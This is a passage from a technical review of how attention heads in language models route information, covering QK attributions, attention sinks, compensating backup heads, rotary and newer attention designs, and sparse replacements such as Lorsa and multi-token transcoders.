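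To check that the head used these directions, they swapped only the parts of the correct item's key and another item's key that lay along the directions. Swapping the parts for both codes moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping random parts of the same size had a much smaller effect.

### Categories and binding in language models

Lee and colleagues then looked for filter heads in Llama 3.1-8B. For each category, such as fruit or animals, they compared keys for items in the requested category with keys for items outside it. All five categories they tested had rank 1, meaning that each corresponded to one direction in queries and one in keys. Swapping the parts of two keys that lay in the resulting five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must use other information too.

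The other case was binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together, including who said what in a conversation. The prompts put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. Earlier research suggested that models use at least two mechanisms. One finds the box by its place in the order, such as the second box mentioned, and the other uses the object's identity.

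To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object but shuffled the pairs, then compared the key at the correct box with the keys at the others. To isolate identity, they compared the correct box with the box that would have been correct if the prompt had asked about a different object. Order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and identity 9 or 10. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. They repeated the category and binding interventions on Qwen 3-4B.

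A score is linear in the query, so researchers can also divide it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder that neither property explains. In one example, the order part gave some support to one wrong box and the identity part to another. The final attention weights might not have revealed either mistake. The division depends on which property the researchers take out first, because any overlap between the two counts towards the first.

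### What each method takes for granted

ACC++ relies on the weight matrix to supply meaningful directions, but the matrix's SVD is not always unique. If a head matches color and shape equally strongly, "color plus shape" and "color minus shape" are just as valid a pair of singular vectors as "color" and "shape". The toy experiments by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella avoided such ties because each pair had a different strength, but real heads may have several channels of nearly equal strength.

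Contrastive covariance could separate color from shape in that case, but only if someone thought to test for them. Lee and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest an unsupervised version as a next step. The property someone chooses to test may also be the wrong unit. In their toy task, heads with enough capacity split each code into separate parts, although the researchers had defined it as a single property.

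The comparison also has to hold everything else constant, which is difficult with ordinary words. English country names are capitalised and fruit names usually aren't, so a "country" direction could partly represent capitalisation. The swaps would not rule this out, because they would move both kinds of information together.

Both methods also have trouble with superposition, where a head uses more features than it has dimensions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs of features to match. The strongest pairs kept their own channels, while the weakest all shared the channel with the smallest singular value. In that channel, a query feature from one pair could match a key feature from another, so a single description of the channel would be misleading. This may matter in practice, because in Pythia the largest contributions to a head's attention often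 came from channels with small singular values.

In Lee and colleagues' task, superposition appeared when the two codes together had more dimensions than the head. The head compressed them into a shared space, and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. Directions found for one code could then carry information about the other, so an intervention on one code would affect both. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real language models.

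Even without superposition inside a head, a single head may be the wrong unit to analyze. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into simpler components without assuming that each belongs to one head. In attention layers, these components were interpretable and usually spanned several heads. An SVD of one head's QK matrix, or a contrastive covariance computed from one head's queries and keys, would capture only part of such a component.

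## What does an explanation of one attention score leave out?

QK attributions and singular directions both explain the score that one head gives to one pair of positions on one prompt. Even a correct explanation of that score may not predict what the head does on other text, or whether it would attend to the same word if the rest of the sentence changed.

### The same head on other text

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and test whether an explanation of a head based on a few prompts holds up more widely. HeadVis shows where a head attends across a large dataset and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens the researcher selects.

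One of them is a "fuzzy" induction head. In a passage of verse, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not appeared earlier, so a head that continues exact repeats would have nothing to match. The QK attributions pair a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the routing is fuzzy. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle".

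The second head was already known to estimate the length of the current line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of long words ("ability" to "interpret") and the two halves of a year ("776" to "1"). To check that these three behaviors are distinct within the head, the team plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The behaviors formed separate clusters.

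When the text contained a year, the QK attributions matched a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three digits that follow. This suggests that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions for individual years did not show this cutoff.

The third head is the one that selects "B" in the multiple-choice question about World War II. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also helps with sentiment labelling and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it seems to match content that the model has marked as relevant with a sign that the model is about to produce such content. The features differ from case to case, but the head's key weights map many of them to similar directions. Luger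 and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job. But they have looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

The fourth head connects things that do not belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in a certain country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city, compared with 20% expected by chance. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key weights change this average to −0.47, so a country's own cities get low scores.

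This rule fits the head's behavior less well on ordinary text. In the passage about a trip to Zambia, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" removed most of the head's attention, as the rule predicts. But when the researchers tried the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, compared with 0.87 for Ivory Coast, so a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original result. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly involve a mismatch, and some did not involve places. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of what the head does.

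### The other positions in the softmax

A score has no fixed meaning by itself, because softmax compares it with the scores at all the other positions:

| Score at the chosen position | Scores at the other positions | Weight on the chosen position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 at each of 1,000 positions | 0.05 |

A QK attribution for the chosen position would be identical in all three rows.

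A feature can also direct attention to a word without contributing to that word's score, by lowering the scores of other words. Suppose two positions both have a score of 2, so each gets half of the attention. If a feature pair then lowers the second score by 3, the weight on the first rises to 0.95. This increase is due entirely to the change in the second score. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object task work partly in this way, by steering attention away from the repeated name.

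Competition also lets a head follow a priority rule, such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". The head only needs to give A a higher score. If A scores 8, B scores 4 and ten other positions score 0, B gets a weight of 0.02. Removing A raises that weight to 0.85 without changing B's score. One example is the head in GPT-2 small that attends to "twitter" instead of "://" in a web address. Luger and colleagues do not know how common such rules are, because they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time.

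For two positions, there is a simple way to include the competition. Softmax makes the ratio of two attention weights depend only on the difference between their scores (again leaving out the square-root scaling):

log(A(q, i) / A(q, j)) = x_qᵀ W_QK (x_i − x_j).

This difference is still bilinear, so researchers can divide it among feature pairs as they would a single score. A key feature that is equally active at both positions cancels out. In the multiple-choice example, attributing the difference between options B and A would remove everything the two share, such as being an answer to the question.

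Choosing which positions to compare is harder when there are thousands. ACC++ addresses this by weighting each competitor by the attention it receives. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important cases of inhibition, so someone has to look through them.

### Attention sinks

The main competitor is often the first token in the text. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. When no position is a good match, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink.

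Sinks take up a large share of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters that directed 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of the heads form strong sinks, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

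Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, one head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is very short, so the head writes almost nothing. They compare this to an "if-else" statement. A QK attribution at the apostrophe would explain the "if" but not the "else", which depends on the first token scoring higher than any ordinary word.

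*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that some tasks require a sink. In the simplest case, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The values of ordinary tokens must carry information for the model to average at the trigger, so the model must avoid attending to those tokens at other positions. Only the first token has nothing to contribute, so any one-layer softmax model that does the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on that token at non-trigger positions. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer. A model whose attention weights do not have to add up to one can do the same task without a sink.

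Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also help by limiting how much positions mix. Without sinks, the vectors at different positions in a deep model might become too similar. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the beginning marker. This supports their idea, but removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input, which could itself make it less stable.

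Whether a QK attribution can explain a sink depends on the model. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to the query bias, a constant vector that the head adds to every query. This vector closely matches the key at the first position, so the first position gets a high score whatever the query token is. They measured the average attention to the first position in most of the model's layers, and then changed one part of the mechanism at a time:

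| Change | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |

The sink therefore depends on a token being first and hardly at all on which token it is. However, many models without a query bias also form sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a different route, in which early MLPs give a few tokens extremely large activations, normalisation turns these into almost the same vector on every prompt, and some heads learn queries that match it. An attribution for a GPT-2 sink would mostly show a bias term, while in these models the match could also involve query-side features.

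Developers can also design models without sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that scales the output of attention according to the query token, and the resulting models had no sink. A gated head can output nothing regardless of where it attends, so its attention pattern no longer shows whether it is active. An explanation therefore has to cover the gate too.

### Other heads that compensate

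Even a complete account of one head's attention is not enough to predict what the model would do without that head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, partly making up for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation when researchers disable single heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, though sometimes larger than the original loss, and it varied widely from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final layer normalisation rather than from other heads. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything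 that remains.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small and tested it on the indirect object task. The model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were compensating for some of the loss. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate effects added together.

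These backups are hard to find in advance because they have little effect while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues look for heads whose removal matters more once the main heads are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

The term "backup" may be misleading. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed one. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts half of what the first adds, so together they add 1.5. If a researcher removes the first component, the second has nothing to subtract, and the score drops by 1.5 instead of 3. The second component seems to compensate for the loss even though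 it follows the same rule as before.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from important neurons in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas components that only switched on after a failure would have shown a flat response at first and then a rise. Of the 68, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal. Gong and colleagues found that the backups respond more as more name movers are removed, which also fits this account. However, the main evidence comes from a single task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth.

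Compensation probably also explains why Kamath and colleagues had to alter fewer heads in the Aunt Sally experiment once they froze the other heads' attention patterns. If the altered heads no longer bring the name to the end of the prompt, heads in later layers receive a different residual stream and compute different queries, so they can begin attending to "Sally" themselves unless their patterns are frozen.

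Freezing the other heads therefore measures how much the chosen heads contributed on the original run, while leaving the others free tests whether the model can do without the chosen heads. The second test is more relevant for someone who wants to stop a model from using a piece of text. Freezing only the attention patterns still lets the model compensate through the values, the MLPs and the normalisation.

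Freezing heads at their original outputs can have effects of its own, so it needs a control. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) disabled one head while freezing four later heads, to see how much of the first head's effect passed through them. Freezing these four removed 3% of the effect, but freezing four comparison heads increased it by 4%, so the 3% is too small to show that the original four mattered.

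### Position in the score

With rotary position embeddings, the score also depends on how far apart the two tokens are. This encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rate of rotation differs between pairs.

Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and each position rotates a vector by another 30 degrees. If the two tokens are at the same position, the score is 1. If they are two positions apart, the angle between the query and key is 60 degrees and the score is 0.5. The score is 0 at three positions apart and −1 at six.

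Writing R_n for the rotation at position n, the score becomes

score(q, k) = (R_q W_Q x_q)ᵀ (R_k W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(k−q) W_K x_k.

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance k − q. For any given prompt, the score is still bilinear, so QK attribution works as before with this new matrix in the middle. But a feature pair's contribution now applies only at that distance. A pair that raises the score for a token three places back might lower it for one six places back.

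A separate matrix for every distance is inconvenient for methods that decompose the matrix itself, which is why ACC++ applies the rotation to the residual stream vectors instead. In the notation used here, Franco and colleagues define

M_q = W_Q⁺ R_q W_Q and M_k = W_K⁺ R_k W_K,

where W⁺ is a matrix that undoes W in the sense that W W⁺ leaves every query or key unchanged. It follows that W_Q M_q = R_q W_Q, and likewise for the keys, so

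score(q, k) = (M_q x_q)ᵀ W_QK (M_k x_k).

W_QK is now the same at all positions. For this to work, researchers must be able to invert the query and key weights this way without large numerical errors. Franco and colleagues confirmed that this is possible for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

The rewriting is exact, but position still matters because a feature with direction v now enters the score as M_k v, a different vector at each position. A singular direction that picks up "name of an aunt" at one position may pick up less of it at another. Any general rule about which features a head matches therefore needs to specify the distances at which it applies.

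### Newer attention designs

Developers have changed attention in several ways to save memory and computing time, and some of these changes matter more than others for explaining routing.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but have their own queries. Each head still has its own W_QK, so QK attribution works unchanged. But *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) points out that removing one shared key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it. To test a single head, a researcher has to change the key only where that head reads it.

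Multi-head latent attention, introduced by DeepSeek, compresses the information at each position into a short vector and computes the keys and values of all heads from it. The rotary encoding applies to a separate part of the key, so the score is the sum of a part with rotation and a part without it. If the normalisation is held fixed, each part can be divided into feature pairs. The shared vector is also a natural place to look for what later positions can read. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes itself as the first interpretability study of this design, so there is little evidence yet about how well existing methods work on it.

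Other models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, use a small additional network to select which earlier positions each token may attend to. A position that the network leaves out gets a weight of zero, even if the head would have given it the highest score. Explaining the attention pattern therefore requires explaining both why the network selected these positions and why the head gave one of them more weight than the others. An attribution of the head's score explains only the second. It doesn't show, for example, that the network left out a position because it scored others higher.

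Linear attention is a larger departure. These layers do not keep a separate key and value for every earlier token. They store everything in one memory matrix and update it at each position. Many models are hybrids that combine such layers with ordinary attention, and the methods for explaining scores apply directly only to the ordinary layers. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update for one design, Kimi Delta Attention. Writing S for the memory, κ for the key and v for the value, it is

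S_i = S_(i−1) D_i + β_i (v_i − S_(i−1) D_i κ_i) κ_iᵀ.

The matrix D_i makes older information fade at a different rate for each dimension of the key. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. The layer writes this difference to the memory with strength β_i, then multiplies the memory by a query to read from it.

Since each update is linear in the values, one can expand the output into a weighted sum of all earlier values. This gives a kind of hidden attention pattern. The weight that position t gives to position i is

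β_i κ_iᵀ P_(i+1) ⋯ P_t q_t, where P_j = D_j (I − β_j κ_j κ_jᵀ).

The weight depends on the key at i, the query at t, and every key in between. Suppose nothing fades, β is 1, and two tokens have the same key of length 1. The later token completely overwrites the earlier one, whose weight becomes zero. In softmax attention, the two would get equal weights. A list of feature pairs from i and t could not explain the zero weight, because the token that caused it is at a third position.

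Mamba models have no explicit attention weights, so whether they have a sink may depend on how researchers reconstruct those weights. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models based on Mamba, a design that compresses the past into a running state. But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) computed a hidden attention pattern for Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the first token's share grows with depth until it dominates in the final layers.

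The most recent change applies attention to layers as well as positions. In an ordinary transformer, every layer reads the plain sum of all earlier outputs. Attention Residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi models, replaces this with a weighted sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

a_l = Σ_i α_(l,i) v_i,

where v_i is the output of an earlier layer and the weights α come from a softmax over layers. The 80-billion-parameter model *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that groups layers into blocks and attends to the total output of each earlier block.

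This new kind of routing is in one respect easier to explain than attention between tokens. Each layer learns a fixed query vector, so the score for an earlier layer depends only on that layer's output. Ignoring normalisation, researchers could divide the score among single features instead of pairs. The weights may also be easier to read in some versions than in others. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) found that the largest weight rises to about 0.6 when layers attend to the change each earlier step made instead of the accumulated total.

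However, most existing methods rely on the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, where a feature written in layer 3 remains available to every later layer and researchers can train one dictionary at each depth. With Attention Residuals, the same feature may reach layer 20 at nearly full strength on one prompt and hardly at all on another, so even the connection between two features at the same token depends on routing.

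## Can an attention layer be rewritten as sparse, readable units?

Transcoders make an MLP layer easier to explain by replacing it with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers have tried to do the same for attention, because a single head is often not a natural unit to explain. They have had more success simplifying an attention layer's output than the computation that determines where it attends.

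### Why a head may be the wrong unit

A single head can do several unrelated jobs. The line-width head, for example, also links the pieces of a split year. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also handle acronyms and copy text. The paper cites earlier work in which attempts to interpret the heads in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them.

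Several heads may also share one job. In attention superposition, as He and colleagues use the term, a layer has more units of behavior than heads. Each unit is spread across several heads, which also hold parts of other units. In 2024, researchers built an artificial case in which two heads stored five units.

A job may also need many dimensions. For example, a head that continues any repeated text has to match and copy any word, and neither task can be done with a single direction.

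Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron that does several jobs is in superposition, but a head that does several jobs may not be. Suppose a neuron responds both to split years and to split words. It can only add more or less of one fixed vector, say (1, 0), to the residual stream, so a later layer needs information from other neurons to tell the two cases apart. Sharing concepts among neurons in this way is superposition. A head writes a vector that depends on what it reads. It could write (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for words, and later layers could distinguish them from this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues have not determined which situation applies to the line-width head.

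Four designs try to find better units. They differ mainly in how much they take over from the original layer:

| Design | Where a unit attends | What a unit writes | Learns how patterns form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Inherited from the original heads | One learned direction | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | A learned mixture of the original heads' patterns | One learned direction | No |
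| Lorsa | New query and key weights, shared within a group of units | One learned direction | Yes |
| QK diagonalization | Matched pairs of query and key features | Nothing | Yes |

### Sparse autoencoders on the attention output

The simplest approach is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the output of an attention layer. The output is a sum over heads and key positions, so before the ReLU each feature's activation is also a sum (leaving out a constant):

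f(q) = Σ_h Σ_k w · o_h(q, k).

Here w is the feature's encoder vector and o_h(q, k) is what head h moves from position k to position q. So a researcher can see which heads and earlier words activated a feature. According to He and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues used such SAEs in 2024 and found features that several heads contributed to.

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported several attempts to rewrite attention. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. They found attention-output features broadly interpretable and added them to attribution graphs. The graphs then showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information, whereas an ordinary graph adds up all the routes. This helped less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already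 in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

These SAEs can't explain why a head attended where it did, because they decompose only the result of that attention. A feature also isn't tied to particular heads, and each head's contribution to it may differ from prompt to prompt.

### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder includes the movement between positions in the feature itself. Jermyn and colleagues built it from three parts:

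1. An encoder computes how active each feature is at every key position.
2. Each feature has its own attention pattern, which is a learned mixture of the patterns of the original heads. This pattern carries the feature's activation to the query positions.
3. A decoder writes one fixed direction per feature at the query position.

If z_f(k) is the activation of feature f at key position k, the amount that arrives at query position q is

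u_f(q) = Σ_k [Σ_h m_(f,h) A_h(q, k)] z_f(k).

The A's are the original attention patterns and the m's are the feature's mixing weights. For example, suppose one head divides its attention equally between "Sally" and "the", and another does so between "Sally" and "was". A feature that gives both heads a mixing weight of 1 has a pattern of 1 on "Sally" and 0.5 on each of the other words, so it singles out "Sally" even though neither head does. If the mixture also includes a pattern in which each position attends only to itself, a feature can compute locally, as an MLP does.

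The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code broke its pattern. Features for continuing repeated text relied mainly on known induction heads and often had nearly identical mixing weights. Other groups of features with similar mixing weights seemed to track position in a sentence or help predict delimiters.

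Jermyn and colleagues then used these transcoders to test whether the original heads are adequate units. They trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected words that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether researchers can choose features for the content first and then explain how heads move them. They trained an ordinary SAE and used its features in a single-head version of the transcoder, without letting the features adapt to the attention task. The resulting features were much harder to interpret. Reconstruction of the output was somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, but elsewhere it was about as good or substantially worse. They concluded that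 where information moves and what moves are probably coupled. The QK and OV circuits are separate in the equations for a head, but learning both together may give a shorter description than treating them independently.

Another experiment tested whether units extend across layers. The team trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. The combined SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. A method that rewrites one layer at a time may therefore split a unit that spans two layers.

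Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns and do not explain how those patterns form. Jermyn and colleagues consider this acceptable in many cases, because the examples that activate a feature can make its purpose clear. Reusing the patterns is not enough to explain how a model answers a multiple-choice question, where the interesting step is choosing which answer to attend to.

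### Lorsa: a layer with thousands of small heads

To explain the patterns as well, a replacement has to compute its own. The Anthropic team first tried a wide attention layer with many heads, which learned to imitate the original layer. They wanted the training to separate unrelated jobs but keep a single complex job together, and found a penalty with the right theoretical properties. For each head it is

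[N(W_QK) · N(W_OV)]^β, with β between 1/2 and 1,

where N is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

If β is 3/4 and every singular value is 1, a head that contains four unrelated rules, such as "keep … in" leading to "mind", has four singular values in each circuit and a penalty of (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8. Four separate heads with one rule each would have a total penalty of only 4, so splitting the head lowers the penalty. Under the same assumptions, a head that has to match any of four words and copy any of four pieces of information also has a penalty of 8. Replacing it would take 16 one-dimensional heads, one for each combination, with a total penalty of 16, so keeping this head whole gives the lower penalty.

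The trained layer contained some recognisable heads, including induction heads, but the results were messy and the team could not fix the training problems. They thought the approach could probably work, though not easily.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, is a more successful design of this general kind. He and colleagues replace each attention layer with thousands of small heads, which work as follows:

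1. Each Lorsa head computes queries and keys with as many dimensions as an original head's, and turns their scores into an attention pattern with softmax.
2. Its value at each position is a single number, v(k).
3. It adds up these numbers using the attention weights, which gives its activation z(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) v(k).
4. At each position, the layer keeps only the K heads with the largest activations. Each of these writes its one output direction, multiplied by z(q).

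Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's. The two main versions had these sizes:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
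| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

The separate terms A(q, k) v(k) show which earlier words activated a Lorsa head. One head in Pythia-160M continues repeated text only when the next word is "you", whereas an ordinary induction head would do so for any next word. Its query side responds to features for the current word, such as "thank" or "with", and its key side responds to features for "you" and for that word having come just before.

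He and colleagues also found heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. For "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the last position. One is active when that number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three heads identify 62 in a similar way. The researchers also found heads that attend from the rest of a sentence back to words on one theme, such as the presidency. They suggest that these heads keep later predictions on topic.

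He and colleagues compared how interpretable Lorsa heads and SAE features are by having GPT-4o describe each unit from examples and then predict its behavior on other text. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, significantly lower in 3, and not significantly different in 15. This supports rough parity but not a clear advantage for Lorsa. Both methods scored worse in deeper layers.

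### How much does Lorsa explain about routing?

A Lorsa head writes in only one direction, but its query and key weights remain complex. Performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues gave queries and keys fewer dimensions than they had in the original heads, or used fewer sets of query and key weights than there were original heads. They think this suggests that a single unit may need several dimensions for routing.

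To keep the model small enough to train, groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share their query and key weights. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to one original attention head with a limit on how many output dimensions can be active. Lorsa heads in the same group often do related things, but in some groups they have no clear connection. Because they share weights, it is uncertain whether each Lorsa head has a separate explanation.

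Another experiment measured how much Lorsa gains from learning new attention patterns. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained when it learned new query and key weights, and 12.4% when it kept the original ones. He et al. conclude that the learned weights capture something the original ones do not. But the gain is small, so most of Lorsa's accuracy does not depend on finding better patterns.

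Lorsa is also trained to match the original layer's output, not its attention patterns. Two layers could attend to different words and still produce nearly the same output, for example if those words contain the same information. A QK attribution for a Lorsa head explains why that head attends where it does, but only an experiment on the original model can establish that the same features matter there.

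Limiting each unit to one output direction can also make an explanation longer. Luger et al. note that it divides a job with many possible outputs, such as copying repeated text, among many units. He et al. list separate Lorsa heads for continuing last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Each head may be easy to describe, but a reader could miss that they all follow the same rule.

Early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads that affect each other's queries or keys, as heads do in the classic induction circuit. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a toy transformer. They replaced all its computation with sparse parts and found clean circuits running through the whole model. They also reported a new type of induction head, which matches characters inside tokens instead of whole tokens.

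### Matching one query feature with one key feature

QK diagonalization tries to simplify the routing directly. Instead of considering every combination of a query feature and a key feature, as an ordinary QK attribution does, Jermyn and colleagues learned two sets of features in which each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number:

score(q, k) = Σ_i f_i(q) g_i(k).

Here f_i and g_i are the activations of the matching query and key features. With 50 pairs active, there are 50 terms to read instead of 2,500. The researchers add up the terms, apply softmax, and train the features to reproduce the original attention pattern using as few active features as possible.

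The simplest version is rank-1, where each feature reads one direction on each side. The team could not find a setup that reproduced the original patterns accurately with few active features. The number of active features must be well below the head's dimension (64 in GPT-2 small) to be useful, because an ordinary attention score is already a sum of one product per dimension.

In almost every variation, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, no matter how many features the researchers allowed. When they studied one head at a time, most of the other features were never active. When they studied several heads together, half of the remaining features raised the attention scores and half lowered them, so the effects cancelled out.

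The induction features were often readable and more complex than exact repetition. Some matched surnames or words for directions, and another matched syllables that begin with C or K. The method found real structure, but not enough to rebuild a whole attention pattern.

The team suspected that rank-1 features are too simple and began testing features that read several dimensions at once. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that one-dimensional units cannot approximate every head. They think most units might need only two to six dimensions, which could be manageable, but some might need nearly as many dimensions as a full head.

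This is consistent with the finding by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella that one to four channels often explain why a head prefers one position. Their result concerns particular choices on one task, and different prompts can use different channels. QK diagonalization, however, has to reproduce the attention to every position on any text.

### Why so many learned units never activate

Sparse replacements for attention also have many dead units, which never activate and waste computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) connects the dead units to attention outputs occupying fewer dimensions than the vectors that contain them.

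They measure this with the effective rank. They take the singular values of a large collection of activations and divide each by their total to get proportions p_i. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i).

A four-dimensional activation has an effective rank of 4 if it varies equally in all four dimensions, and 2 if it varies equally in two and not at all in the others. Across several families of models, the effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of its contribution to the model's predictions. For MLP outputs, it took 95.3% of the dimensions.

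The output matrix W_O causes much of the low effective rank in attention outputs by shrinking some directions that the heads' combined outputs would otherwise use. Training normally starts with features pointing in random directions. When many directions are little used, some of these features may have too little to respond to and never become useful. Wang and colleagues found more dead features when activations had a lower effective rank.

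To prevent dead features, active subspace initialization finds the directions in which the activations vary most and projects the initial features onto them. Combined with an optimizer that updates only the parameters in use, it reduced the share of dead features in an SAE with a million features from 87% to less than 1%.

The method also reduced dead units in Lorsa and improved its accuracy. It initializes each group of Lorsa heads with one original head's query and key weights and the directions that head uses. The replacement then takes less compute to train to a given quality, but its query and key weights are no easier to read. Wang and colleagues also do not establish exactly how the low-dimensional outputs lead to dead features.

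### Replacing both parts of every layer

Researchers can build a complete replacement model by using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs, so that both parts of each layer consist of sparse units. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced a public tool that traces a replacement of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, also built this replacement. It has about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at a time.

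Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the tool's graphs, in which circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent Lorsa units. Selecting a triangle shows the unit's QK attribution and which earlier words activated it. A route from "Dallas" to the final position therefore passes through a unit with its own attention pattern, whereas in a standard attribution graph it would be only an edge.

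This lets researchers outside large companies study routing on any prompt without training anything themselves. But the results primarily explain the replacement, which computes its own attention patterns. A test like the Aunt Sally experiment would still be needed to confirm the explanation in the original model.

### Splitting the weights instead of replacing the layer

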